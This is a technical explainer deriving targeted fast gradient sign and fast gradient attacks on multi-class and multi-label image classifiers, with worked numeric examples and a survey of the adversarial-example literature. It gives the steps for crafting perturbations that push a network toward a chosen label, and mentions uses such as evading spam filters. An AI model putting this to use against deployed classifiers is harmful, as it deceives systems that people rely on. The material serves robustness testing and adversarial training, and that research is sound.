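# Targeted fast gradient sign and fast gradient attacks on multi-class and multi-label neural networks

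## Background: network outputs, input gradients and targeted attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGS) and the fast gradient method (FG) alter the input of a trained neural network so that the network gives an answer chosen in advance. Both compute a single gradient and move the input one step. The change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such a procedure an attack even when people use it to test their own networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGS for networks that assign each image to exactly one class. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) extended FGS and FG to networks that can attach several labels to the same image.

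### One photograph, two kinds of network

Suppose a network is given a photograph of a woman standing next to a sheep, and its only possible answers are "person", "sheep" and "car". Its last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each answer. A logit can be any real number. In this example, the logits are 3 for person, 2 for sheep and −2 for car.

A multi-class network treats the three as mutually exclusive. It passes the logits through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over all classes:

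pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the largest output. Here that class is "person", so the answer leaves out the sheep.

A multi-label network passes each logit separately through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every label. These numbers need not sum to 1. The network assigns every label whose number reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a label applies at that threshold when its logit is zero or more.

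| | Logit | Softmax output | Sigmoid output | Multi-label decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3 | 0.727 | 0.953 | applies |
| sheep | 2 | 0.268 | 0.881 | applies |
| car | −2 | 0.005 | 0.119 | does not apply |

The difference affects what an attacker has to change. Suppose that a small change to the photograph raises the sheep logit from 2 to 4 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. In the multi-class network, the softmax output for "sheep" rises to 0.730, the output for "person" drops to 0.268, and the answer flips to "sheep". In the multi-label network, the sigmoid output for "sheep" rises from 0.881 to 0.982, the output for "person" stays at 0.953, and both labels still apply. To remove "person", the attacker has to lower its logit from 3 to below zero, and must also keep the sheep logit at zero or above if "sheep" is to remain.

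The example uses the same logits for both networks for convenience, but the two designs are closely related. Song and colleagues built their multi-label network from Inception v3, a multi-class image classifier, by replacing its softmax layer with sigmoids and retraining it. Their photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, two standard collections with 20 labels, of which "person" is the most common and "sheep" the rarest. A multi-class network with 20 classes has 20 possible answers, while a multi-label network with 20 yes-or-no labels has 2²⁰, a little over a million.

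### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and attacking both start from a loss, a number that is small when the network's output agrees with a stated answer and large when it disagrees. Softmax networks usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the stated class. In the example, the loss is 0.32 if the stated answer is "person", 1.32 if it is "sheep" and 5.32 if it is "car". Multi-label networks need a loss with a term for every label.

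During training, the stated answer is the correct one and the photograph stays fixed. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers with the chain rule and finds, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program then shifts the weights to reduce the loss. In an attack, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes how fast the loss would rise if each value in the *photograph* rose a little. These numbers form the input gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that backpropagation supplies this derivative as readily as the one for the weights.

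The tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, computes an input gradient in a few lines of code. It loads the trained image classifier MobileNetV2, freezes its weights, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to a picture of a Labrador. The picture is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so the gradient has 150,528 entries. An entry of 0.02 means that raising the corresponding colour value by a small amount δ raises the loss by about 0.02δ. A negative entry means that raising the value lowers the loss.

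The entries of the input gradient depend on which answer the attacker uses to compute the loss. The gradients for "person" and "car" differ even on the same photograph. An attacker who wants the network to answer "car" computes the loss for "car" and moves the pixels against its gradient to reduce that loss. However, the entries are slopes at the unaltered photograph, and the slopes may be different after a step.

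Computing the input gradient exactly requires the network's architecture and all of its weights. Both FGS and FG assume that the attacker has these, which is called white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly to include knowledge of the training data. It concedes that the assumption is very strong but defends it as a way of testing a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the assumption realistic, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack the substitute and apply the result to the original network. Developers who test their own network already meet the assumption, since they have the weights.

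### Adversarial examples and targets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong, while a human would still give the original answer. Carlini and Wagner define this precisely for multi-class networks. Let C(x) be the class that the network assigns to an input x, and let C*(x) be the correct class. An altered input x′ is a *targeted* adversarial example for a class t ≠ C*(x) if C(x′) = t and x′ is close to x by some chosen measure of distance. An *untargeted* adversarial example must also be close to x, but only has to satisfy C(x′) ≠ C*(x).

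If the correct class for the photograph is "person", an untargeted attack succeeds whether the network outputs "sheep" or "car". An attack that targets "car" fails if the network outputs "sheep", even though that output is also wrong. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore not comparable.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target. In the example, the logit for "sheep" is one unit below the logit for "person", and the logit for "car" is five units below it. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It used ImageNet, a large photograph collection, usually with 1,000 classes, on which an untargeted attack may only change the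 prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. For a multi-label network, a single class doesn't fully describe the target, so the attacker has to specify which labels to change and which to keep.

Papers differ on what counts as adversarial. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), also by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, uses "adversarial image" for any output of the attack procedure, whether or not the network misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner's definition of an adversarial example excludes outputs that leave the network's answer unchanged. One-step methods fail fairly often, so it is safer to call their outputs perturbed images until someone has tested them on the network.

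### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and its size shows how close the two are. Three measures of that size matter here. For example, an image with only four values, each on the usual scale from 0 to 255, might have the perturbation (4, −2, 2, 1).

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of sign. Here it is 4.
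- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √25 = 5.
- The root mean square deviation (RMSD) averages the squares before taking the root: √(25/4) = 2.5. It equals the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values.

The perturbation (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5) also has an L2 norm of 5 and an RMSD of 2.5, but its L∞ norm is 2.5 rather than 4, because the change is spread evenly. FGS likewise changes every value by the same amount, except where the gradient is zero or the pixel range cuts the step short. FG changes some values much more than others. A limit on one norm is therefore a different constraint from a limit on another, so it helps to check which one an author means. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, describe the L2 distance as "root-mean-square", although their formula does not divide by the number of values.

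The L2 norm is twice the RMSD for four values and about 388 times the RMSD for the Labrador picture, which has 150,528 values. Changing every value in that picture by one level gives an L∞ norm of 1, an RMSD of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388. An L2 norm of 5 over the whole picture is an RMSD of about 0.013. If that change were spread evenly, saving the image in whole levels would erase it. Song and colleagues report the size of their perturbations as RMSD, which has the advantage of not growing with the size of the picture.

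The size of a perturbation also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues use 0 to 255, Carlini and Wagner use 0 to 1, and the TensorFlow tutorial uses −1 to 1. A change of 0.01 is 2.55 levels out of 255 on the 0 to 1 scale, and half that on the −1 to 1 scale. None of these norms exactly matches what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner leave constructing a better measure to future work.

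### From a costly search to a single step

People were fooling classifiers well before deep networks became common. NIST cites 2004 work on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters, and the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) criticizes research on deep networks for repeatedly rediscovering what the older field already knew. The problem drew wide attention when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small to see could make deep image classifiers, then the best available, fail. The paper also coined the term "adversarial example". According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack the same year and tested it on simpler classifiers and small networks.

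Szegedy and colleagues found their examples by optimisation. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method, it looks for an image x′ that minimises

c · ‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, t)

while every pixel stays within its valid range. The left-hand term keeps the new image near the old one, the loss pulls it towards the target class t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attacker runs a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS on this expression, then repeats the whole run with other values of c to find the smallest perturbation that still works. This finds examples reliably, but each one takes many gradient computations.

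Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one gradient computation and one step. They argued that common networks behave almost linearly, so the gradient at the original image remains a usable guide some distance away from it. In their best-known example, an untargeted attack, a step of 0.007 per colour value makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On the scale of that network's inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. The method is faster than the search but less precise, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was never meant to find the smallest perturbation.

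A one-step attack computes the gradient once, at the original input, and uses it to make the entire change. An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

A single step takes little compute, which makes it attractive for quick robustness checks. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues ran the untargeted one-step method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and even the smallest steps cut the accuracy of Inception v3 by about half. Such a drop is good evidence of a weakness, but withstanding the attack is much weaker evidence of robustness because, as Kurakin and colleagues caution, none of their attack methods guarantees a misclassification.

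Developers also use one-step attacks for adversarial training, in which they add perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set. They have to keep generating new images because the network changes as it trains. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the L-BFGS search required too much computation for this, and they proposed their method partly to solve this problem.

Song and colleagues add two motives specific to multi-label networks. A spammer might want a system to miss the advertising in a picture but still label the picture "scenery", so that it reaches people who like landscapes. The administrator of a service might use the same technique to protect users, perturbing their data so that a hostile classifier can no longer infer sensitive attributes.

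## Computing the single step for a multi-class network

A targeted attack on a multi-class network starts with a photograph x, a target class t and a limit ε on the size of the perturbation r. The attacker wants the r within that limit that minimizes L(x + r, t), the loss for class t. Finding this r exactly is intractable for neural networks in general, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow note in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016). FGS and FG instead solve a simpler problem that has an exact solution. They share the same derivation and differ only in the norm used to measure r.

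### Deriving both steps

Let g be the input gradient of the loss for class t. Close to x, the loss is roughly its present value plus each slope multiplied by the distance moved along it:

L(x + r, t) ≈ L(x, t) + g·r, where g·r = Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ

The first term does not depend on r, so the attacker has to make g·r as negative as possible while keeping the norm of r at or below ε.

Under an L∞ limit, each input value may move by up to ε, whatever the others do. The best choice for each value is to move the full distance against its slope: down if gᵢ is positive, up if it is negative. This gives the FGS step:

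r = −ε sign(g)

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. Each entry gᵢ contributes −ε|gᵢ| to the sum, so the predicted reduction in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Under an L2 limit, the values share one budget, and moving one of them further leaves less for the rest. The sum g·r equals ‖g‖₂‖r‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is most negative when r has the full length ε and points exactly opposite to g. This gives the FG step:

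r = −ε g/‖g‖₂

The predicted reduction is ε‖g‖₂.

If an image has four values and the gradient is g = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient's L1 norm is 0.9 and its L2 norm is 0.5.

| Step | Perturbation | L∞ norm | L2 norm | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS, ε = 2 | (−2, 2, −2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| FG, ε = 4 | (−3.2, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8) | 3.2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| FG, ε = 2.5 | (−2, 1, −1, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

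FG gives the largest predicted reduction under a limit on L2 length, and FGS gives the largest under a limit on the change to any single value. When both steps have an L2 length of 4, FG has the larger predicted reduction, but it changes the first value by 3.2. An attacker who may change no value by more than 2 has to shorten the FG step to the one in the last row, and FGS then has the larger predicted reduction.

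The same reasoning covers other norms. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives the solutions for L2, L∞ and L1. With an L1 limit, the attacker puts the entire perturbation on the value with the largest slope. If several entries tie for the largest, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that any division of the perturbation among them is equally good. In general, a limit of ε on the Lp norm of the perturbation leads to a reduction of ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) builds a family of worst-case perturbations on this rule.

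Neither step depends on the size of the gradient, because doubling every entry of g changes neither its signs nor its direction. ε affects only how far the image moves, so before clipping all the candidates lie on a single line through x, as *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) observes. One gradient computation is therefore enough to try every step size.

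### Why the targeted step subtracts the gradient

The original FGS is untargeted. It adds the gradient for the correct class y, whereas the targeted version subtracts the gradient for the target t:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

To change an untargeted step into a targeted one, a program must replace the true label y with the target t and subtract the loss gradient instead of adding it. If it only replaces the label, it adds the gradient for t and makes the target less likely. If it only changes the sign, it subtracts the gradient for y and makes the network more confident in the correct answer.

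The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares the untargeted and targeted steps with training. The untargeted step raises the loss that training reduced, and so partly undoes training. The targeted step reduces a loss, as training does, but it does so for the original picture falsely paired with the label t.

### The softmax gradient

Backpropagation starts at the logits. Written out in logits, the cross-entropy loss for class t is

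L = −ln pₜ = ln(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − zₜ

Differentiating the first term with respect to zᵢ gives exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The second term contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the other classes. The gradient at the logits is therefore

∂L/∂z = p − eₜ

where eₜ is the one-hot vector for the target, with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. The entries always add up to zero.

With logits (2, 0, −1), the softmax outputs are about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). If the third class is the target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (0.844, 0.114, −0.958). Moving the logits against this gradient raises the third and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the first falls nearly as fast as the third rises, while the second falls only a little.

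The untargeted step adds the gradient for the correct class. If that is the first class, the gradient is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). Adding it lowers the first logit and raises the second almost three times as fast as the third, so the step pushes mostly towards the second most likely class. In a network with only two classes, adding the gradient for the correct class gives the same direction as subtracting the gradient for the wrong one, so targeted and untargeted FGS are the same.

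An attacker cannot set the logits directly and has to move them through the pixels. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

g = Σⱼ pⱼ∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓzₜ

This is the average of the logits' own input gradients, weighted by probability, minus the one for the target. Suppose the network is linear and has three input values, with these slopes:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
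| Second logit | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third logit (target) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss for the third class (g) | 1.80 | 0.11 | −1.80 |

An FGS step with ε = 1 changes the inputs by (−1, −1, 1). The logits go from (2, 0, −1) to (0, −1, 1), the target's probability rises from 0.042 to 0.665, and the network now outputs the third class. With ε = 0.5, the logits become (1, −0.5, 0), which lowers the loss, but the network still outputs the first class.

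The two logits tie at ε = 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for a linear classifier, the duality behind the two steps also gives this distance as the gap between the scores divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. Here the gap is 3 and its gradient is (2, 0, −2), which has an L1 norm of 4, so the distance is 3/4 = 0.75. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) applies the same formula to other classifiers after linearising them, so for a deep network the result is an estimate.

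An FG step of the same L2 length, about 1.73, changes the inputs by roughly (−1.22, −0.08, 1.22). The target's probability reaches 0.73, slightly more than with FGS. The second logit rises from 0 to 1.07, although lowering it would have reduced the loss. This happens because increasing the third input raises both the second and third logits, but raises the target's more. The same pixel changes affect every logit, so they cannot always move each one in the direction that would reduce the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues make a related point about softmax regression, where one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all the classes.

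### How far the linear approximation holds

In the three-input example, the loss for the target starts at 3.17, and FGS at ε = 1 is predicted to reduce it by 3.72. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible. The actual loss after the step is 0.41. The prediction is too large because the softmax is not linear, although the logits are linear in the inputs, and the slope of the loss flattens as the target gains probability.

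For a linear network, the loss after a step is never lower than the gradient predicts, because the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, meaning that its graph never drops below a tangent. A targeted step therefore reduces the loss by at most the predicted amount, while an untargeted step increases it by at least the predicted amount.

Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a matching asymmetry between untargeted and targeted FGS for a linear layer followed by a softmax. Untargeted FGS never lowers the loss for the correct class, however large ε is. For targeted FGS, they prove only that the loss for the target does not rise when ε is below a bound that depends on the weights and the image. A long step can raise that loss because a class with almost no probability barely affects the gradient, yet its logit may rise faster than the target's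 and overtake it if the step is long enough.

Many deep networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, the logits are an exactly linear function of the input. Dou and colleagues therefore extend both results to deep ReLU networks only for an ε small enough that no unit switches. They claim in their abstract that targeted FGS can make such a network put any image into any prescribed class, but they prove only that the target's loss does not increase. That loss can fall while another class still has the highest logit, as happened at ε = 0.5.

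The argument that led Goodfellow and colleagues to rely on the approximation starts with a single linear unit, which computes w·x for a weight vector w. A perturbation of ε sign(w) raises the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. If a unit took all 150,528 values of the Labrador picture as inputs and had weights of size 0.01, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 would shift its output by about 10.5. Random signs would typically shift it by less than 0.03, because most of the contributions would cancel.

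For logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to such a unit, FGS gives the exact worst-case perturbation under an L∞ limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of digit images. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an untargeted step of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way because designers choose components such as ReLUs for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. At the same step size, a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

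*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". Later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against its strict form. The paper traced where networks stop being linear along a given direction. It found that an image and its FGS counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that networks are significantly more non-linear along the FGS direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

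The step can still be useful despite that conclusion. When a network passes through many linear pieces with similar slopes, the gradient at x points in a helpful direction across them. But the conclusion means that the guarantee for ReLU networks may cover only very small steps.

### Choosing the target class

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote FGS only in its untargeted form. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues give the one-step version for a target class, with the minus sign. They allow any target that is unlikely to be the true class. Their "step l.l." method uses the class that the network predicts is least likely for that image, and "step rnd." uses a random class.

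Kurakin and colleagues had already used the least likely class in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, because for a well-trained classifier it is usually very unlike the true one. A successful attack then makes the classifier do something like mistake a dog for an airplane. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that confusing two similar classes is easy to cause and relatively harmless. Targeting the least likely class avoids such trivial successes but makes the attack harder. Neither way of choosing the target class requires the true label, which matters in adversarial training.

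Suppose the network is confident in its present answer y and gives the target t almost no probability. The softmax output p is then close to the one-hot vector for y, so the input gradient is close to ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓzₜ. The step is almost entirely aimed at reducing the gap between these two logits. Changing the target replaces only the second term, so steps towards different targets share the part that lowers the logit for y.

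When the target class is drawn at random, it is simplest to exclude the class the network already outputs, because a targeted step toward that class strengthens the present answer. Without this exclusion, the draw picks that class for about one image in a thousand with 1,000 classes and one in ten with ten classes. Finding the easiest target, one of the cases Carlini and Wagner report, takes more computation. The attacker has to try every wrong class with its own gradient, up to 999 of them on ImageNet, and loses most of the speed of a one-step method.

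An attacker with a specific goal can't choose the target class freely, because the goal determines it. Targeting the least likely class or a random class is a convention for testing. Anyone who reports a success rate for targeted FGS has to say which convention they used.

### Where the L2 step came from

Several papers on training developed the L2-normalised step within about a year. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) looked for the small change to an input that most alters the network's whole output distribution. Their method needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled data. In November 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* used the ordinary classification loss and gave the L2 step in closed form. It credits the Miyato paper with using the L2 norm earlier for a different objective.

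Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow then applied the L2 step to text. A word is a discrete symbol and can't be changed by a small amount. But a text network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers (256 in one of their experiments), so they perturbed the embeddings instead. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a passage into one long vector and divided the gradient by the L2 norm of the whole, which lets some words move much further than others. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size so that the network could not make a perturbation of fixed length negligible by learning very large embeddings.

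A perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word, and an outsider normally can't access the embedding layer. Miyato and colleagues therefore presented the step as a way to make a classifier generalise better and said it was not meant as a defence against attackers.

The minus sign alone doesn't show whether an attack is targeted. Their formula, r = −ε g/‖g‖₂, looks exactly like the targeted FG step, but their g is the gradient of the log-probability of the *correct* label. Log-probability is the negative of the loss, so subtracting its gradient raises the loss, and the step is untargeted.

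For images, Kurakin and colleagues list the untargeted step as "fast grad. L2" and credit it to the 2015 work on virtual adversarial training. Song and colleagues use the targeted form, which they call a variation of FGS with L2 normalisation.

### What the names mean

The names FGS and FG for the two steps go back at least to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) still uses them, pairing FGS with the L∞ norm and FG with the L2 norm. Other authors call the sign step FGSM. Ross (2018) uses both TGSM and FGSM in the section headings of *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. The terms "step l.l." and "step rnd." also refer to targeted sign steps.

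The abbreviation FGM is the least dependable, since it can stand for the L2 step, a step along the gradient without any normalisation, or the whole family of one-step methods. Two other methods have similar names. Kurakin and colleagues also tried "fast grad. L∞", which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L∞" method. It divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so unlike in FGS, only the value with the steepest gradient moves by the full ε, though both methods keep every change within ε. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a "Fast Gradient Value" method that uses the raw gradient and does not limit how much any pixel changes.

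For the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and ε = 2, the targeted versions of these steps are:

| Name | Formula for r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FGS, FGSM | −ε sign(g) | (−2, 2, −2, −2) |
| FG, fast grad. L2 | −ε g/‖g‖₂ | (−1.6, 0.8, −0.8, −0.4) |
| Fast grad. L∞ | −ε g/‖g‖∞ | (−2, 1, −1, −0.5) |
| Raw gradient, scaled by ε | −ε g | (−0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2) |

Only the raw-gradient step changes if the gradient doubles, which is a drawback for untargeted attacks on confident networks. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, no entry of the softmax gradient exceeds 0.001, so a raw-gradient step may hardly change the image.

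The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which accompanies a widely known collection of attack code, omits the sign function from a formula under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign Method". Checking the code or the output is therefore safer than relying on the documentation. A true FGS step changes every value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε before clipping.

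### What the sign discards

FGS keeps the direction of each change but discards the ranking of the slopes by size. Ross uses this ranking to show which parts of an input matter most to a network. In the four-value example, FGS moves the value with slope 0.1 as far as the one with slope 0.4. FG keeps the ranking and moves the value with slope 0.4 four times as far as the one with slope 0.1.

The cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is the ratio of the reduction predicted for the sign step to that predicted for the gradient step at equal L2 length. If no entry of g is zero, this cosine is ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂), where n is the number of values. In the example, the predicted reductions of 1.8 and 2.0 in the first table give a cosine of 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees. The cosine is 1 if all the entries have the same absolute value, and it approaches 1/√n if one entry dominates. For entries that follow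 a normal distribution around zero, it would be about 0.8 in any large picture.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) made the main case against the sign in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, arguing that the angle between the gradient and its sign vector makes sign-based attacks inefficient. Their simplest replacement scales the gradient to the same L2 length as the sign vector, then clips any change that exceeds the L∞ limit. The abstract reports that this improved targeted attacks on defended networks by 12.7% on average, but the introduction gives 8.3%. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reported gains of 13% to 14% in targeted white-box attacks from a different replacement for the plain sign.

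These results are weak evidence about a single step under an L∞ limit. Applied to the four-value example with a limit of 2, the method of Cheng and colleagues gives (−2, 1.6, −1.6, −0.8). This perturbation is 13 degrees from the ideal direction, half the angle of FGS. But its predicted reduction is 1.52, compared with 1.8 for FGS, because three of its values are smaller in magnitude than the limit. No perturbation within the limit can have a larger predicted reduction than FGS, since FGS solves the linear problem exactly.

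Cheng and colleagues' argument is about iterative attacks. In the early iterations, each step is small compared with the total limit, so clipping does not interfere and the stretched gradient gains more per step than the sign. For the iterations after clipping begins, they give only a qualitative argument. They also focus on black-box attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. The steepest direction on the first network may not be the steepest on the second, so the linear prediction is not enough to determine which step transfers better.

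Which attack performs better can also depend on the norm used to match their perturbations. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* compared untargeted attacks at equal RMSD and found that FGS images transferred to other networks less well than FG images. Equal RMSD means equal L2 length, which favours FG by construction. A comparison at equal L∞ norm would have favoured FGS, at least on the network that supplied the gradient.

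## Stating a multi-label target and computing its gradient

Naming a target class fully specifies the desired output of a multi-class network, but naming one label of a multi-label network leaves the other labels unspecified. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, describe an attacker who has a daylight photograph of a car driving in the rain and wants the network to label it as a car driving at night with no rain. The attacker has to change the daylight and rain labels and keep the car label.

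A multi-label target may flip any subset of the labels, turning each one on or off. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, count 2ˡ subsets for l labels. Choosing 5 labels out of 25 allows more than 53,000 combinations. This is a serious obstacle for universal perturbations, each of which has to work on any image, because learning a separate one for every subset would take exponential time. FGS and FG compute a new perturbation for each image and need only one target at a time, so the number of possible targets doesn't slow them down.

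### Labels to change, hold and ignore

Song and colleagues state a target with two sets of labels. Set A contains the labels that the attack must change, and set B contains those that it must leave as they are. Let y be the correct labels of an image x, and assume that the network gets all of them right. An altered image x* is then a targeted multi-label adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

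- x* is close to x by some chosen measure of distance.
- The correct labels of x* are still y, so a person would see the same things in both images.
- The network's decision differs from y on every label in A and agrees with y on every label in B.

A must contain at least one label, and no label can be in both sets. The remaining labels form a third set, C, and the attacker doesn't care what happens to them. Since each label has only two possible values, putting a label in A determines its new value.

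The spammer with the scenery picture would put "advertising" in A, "scenery" in B and every other label in C. Twenty labels can be divided among the three sets in about 3.5 billion ways.

Under the third condition, an attack with 20 labels in A and B fails if any one of them ends up wrong. For an untargeted attack, Song and colleagues require only that at least one label anywhere is wrong, which is much easier to satisfy.

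The assumption that the network starts out correct also matters, because if the photograph shows a sheep and the network misses it, putting "sheep" in A targets a decision the network has already made. Song and colleagues suggest limiting the label set to labels the network gets right, and in their experiments they use only images on which it gets every label right. An attacker without such images can take the network's own decisions as y.

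Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, list goals from several papers and add one of their own, which is to make the network report as many labels as possible. Most of these goals translate directly into sets:

| Goal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "person" | person | all other labels |
| Add "sheep" | sheep | all other labels |
| Remove one label and add another | the two labels | all other labels |
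| Reverse every label | all labels | empty |
| Hide everything | all labels now present | all labels now absent |
| Show everything | all labels now absent | all labels now present |

C is empty in every row. Liu and colleagues relax the last goal by counting an attack as successful once a chosen number of labels is present, regardless of which ones. Sets A and B can't represent that condition because they contain particular labels.

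Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, point out that some choices of A let a defender detect the attack, for example when the network outputs "car" but not "vehicle". An attack that removes "vehicle" must therefore also remove "car" and "truck". Their method looks up such relations in WordNet, a database of English words, and enlarges A to the smallest set that avoids a contradiction. For their experiments on PASCAL VOC, they added 15 broader labels to the original 20.

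### Writing the target as a vector

Song and colleagues write +1 for a label that applies and −1 for one that doesn't. They define the target as a vector y′, which lists the current value of each label in A followed by the reversed value of each label in B.

Suppose a photograph shows a person and a car but no sheep. The attacker wants the network to drop the label "person", add "sheep" and keep "car", so A = {person, sheep}, B = {car} and C is empty.

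| | Set | Current value y | y′ | Desired value −y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | A | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| sheep | A | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| car | B | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The vector y′ is the exact opposite of what the attacker wants, and −y′ is the desired answer. This looks back to front, but Song and colleagues first use y′ in a constraint, where it makes for compact notation. If fⱼ is the sigmoid score for label j and the threshold is 0.5, they require

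y′ⱼ fⱼ(x + r) ≤ 0.5 y′ⱼ for every label j in A and B

For "person", this means that the score must be at most 0.5. For "sheep" and "car", multiplying by −1 turns the inequality around, so the scores must be at least 0.5. Written in logits, where the threshold is zero, the condition is simply y′ⱼzⱼ ≤ 0. (A score of exactly 0.5 satisfies the constraint in both directions, but Song and colleagues count it as present when they measure results, so a label that has to disappear must fall below 0.5.)

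One inequality per label is enough to specify the target, even though the network can output 2ˡ combinations of labels. Tondi and colleagues use this to simplify their attack, which would otherwise have to compare the target with every other combination.

### The published formulas

Song and colleagues extend the two multi-class steps as follows:

- FGS: x* = clip(x − ε · sgn(∇ₓ loss(−y′, H′(x))))
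- FG: x* = clip(x − ε · ∇ₓ loss(−y′, H′(x)) / ‖∇ₓ loss(−y′, H′(x))‖₂)

H(x) is the network's list of yes-or-no decisions, written as +1 and −1. H′(x) keeps only the decisions for the labels in A and B, in the same order as y′. The loss, which Song and colleagues describe as "sigmoid loss for each label", measures how far H′(x) is from the desired answer −y′. sgn is the sign function, and clip sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 255 to 255.

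Given the input gradient g, both steps are the same as for a multi-class network, because their derivation assumes nothing about the loss. The multi-class and multi-label attacks therefore differ only in how the attacker computes g.

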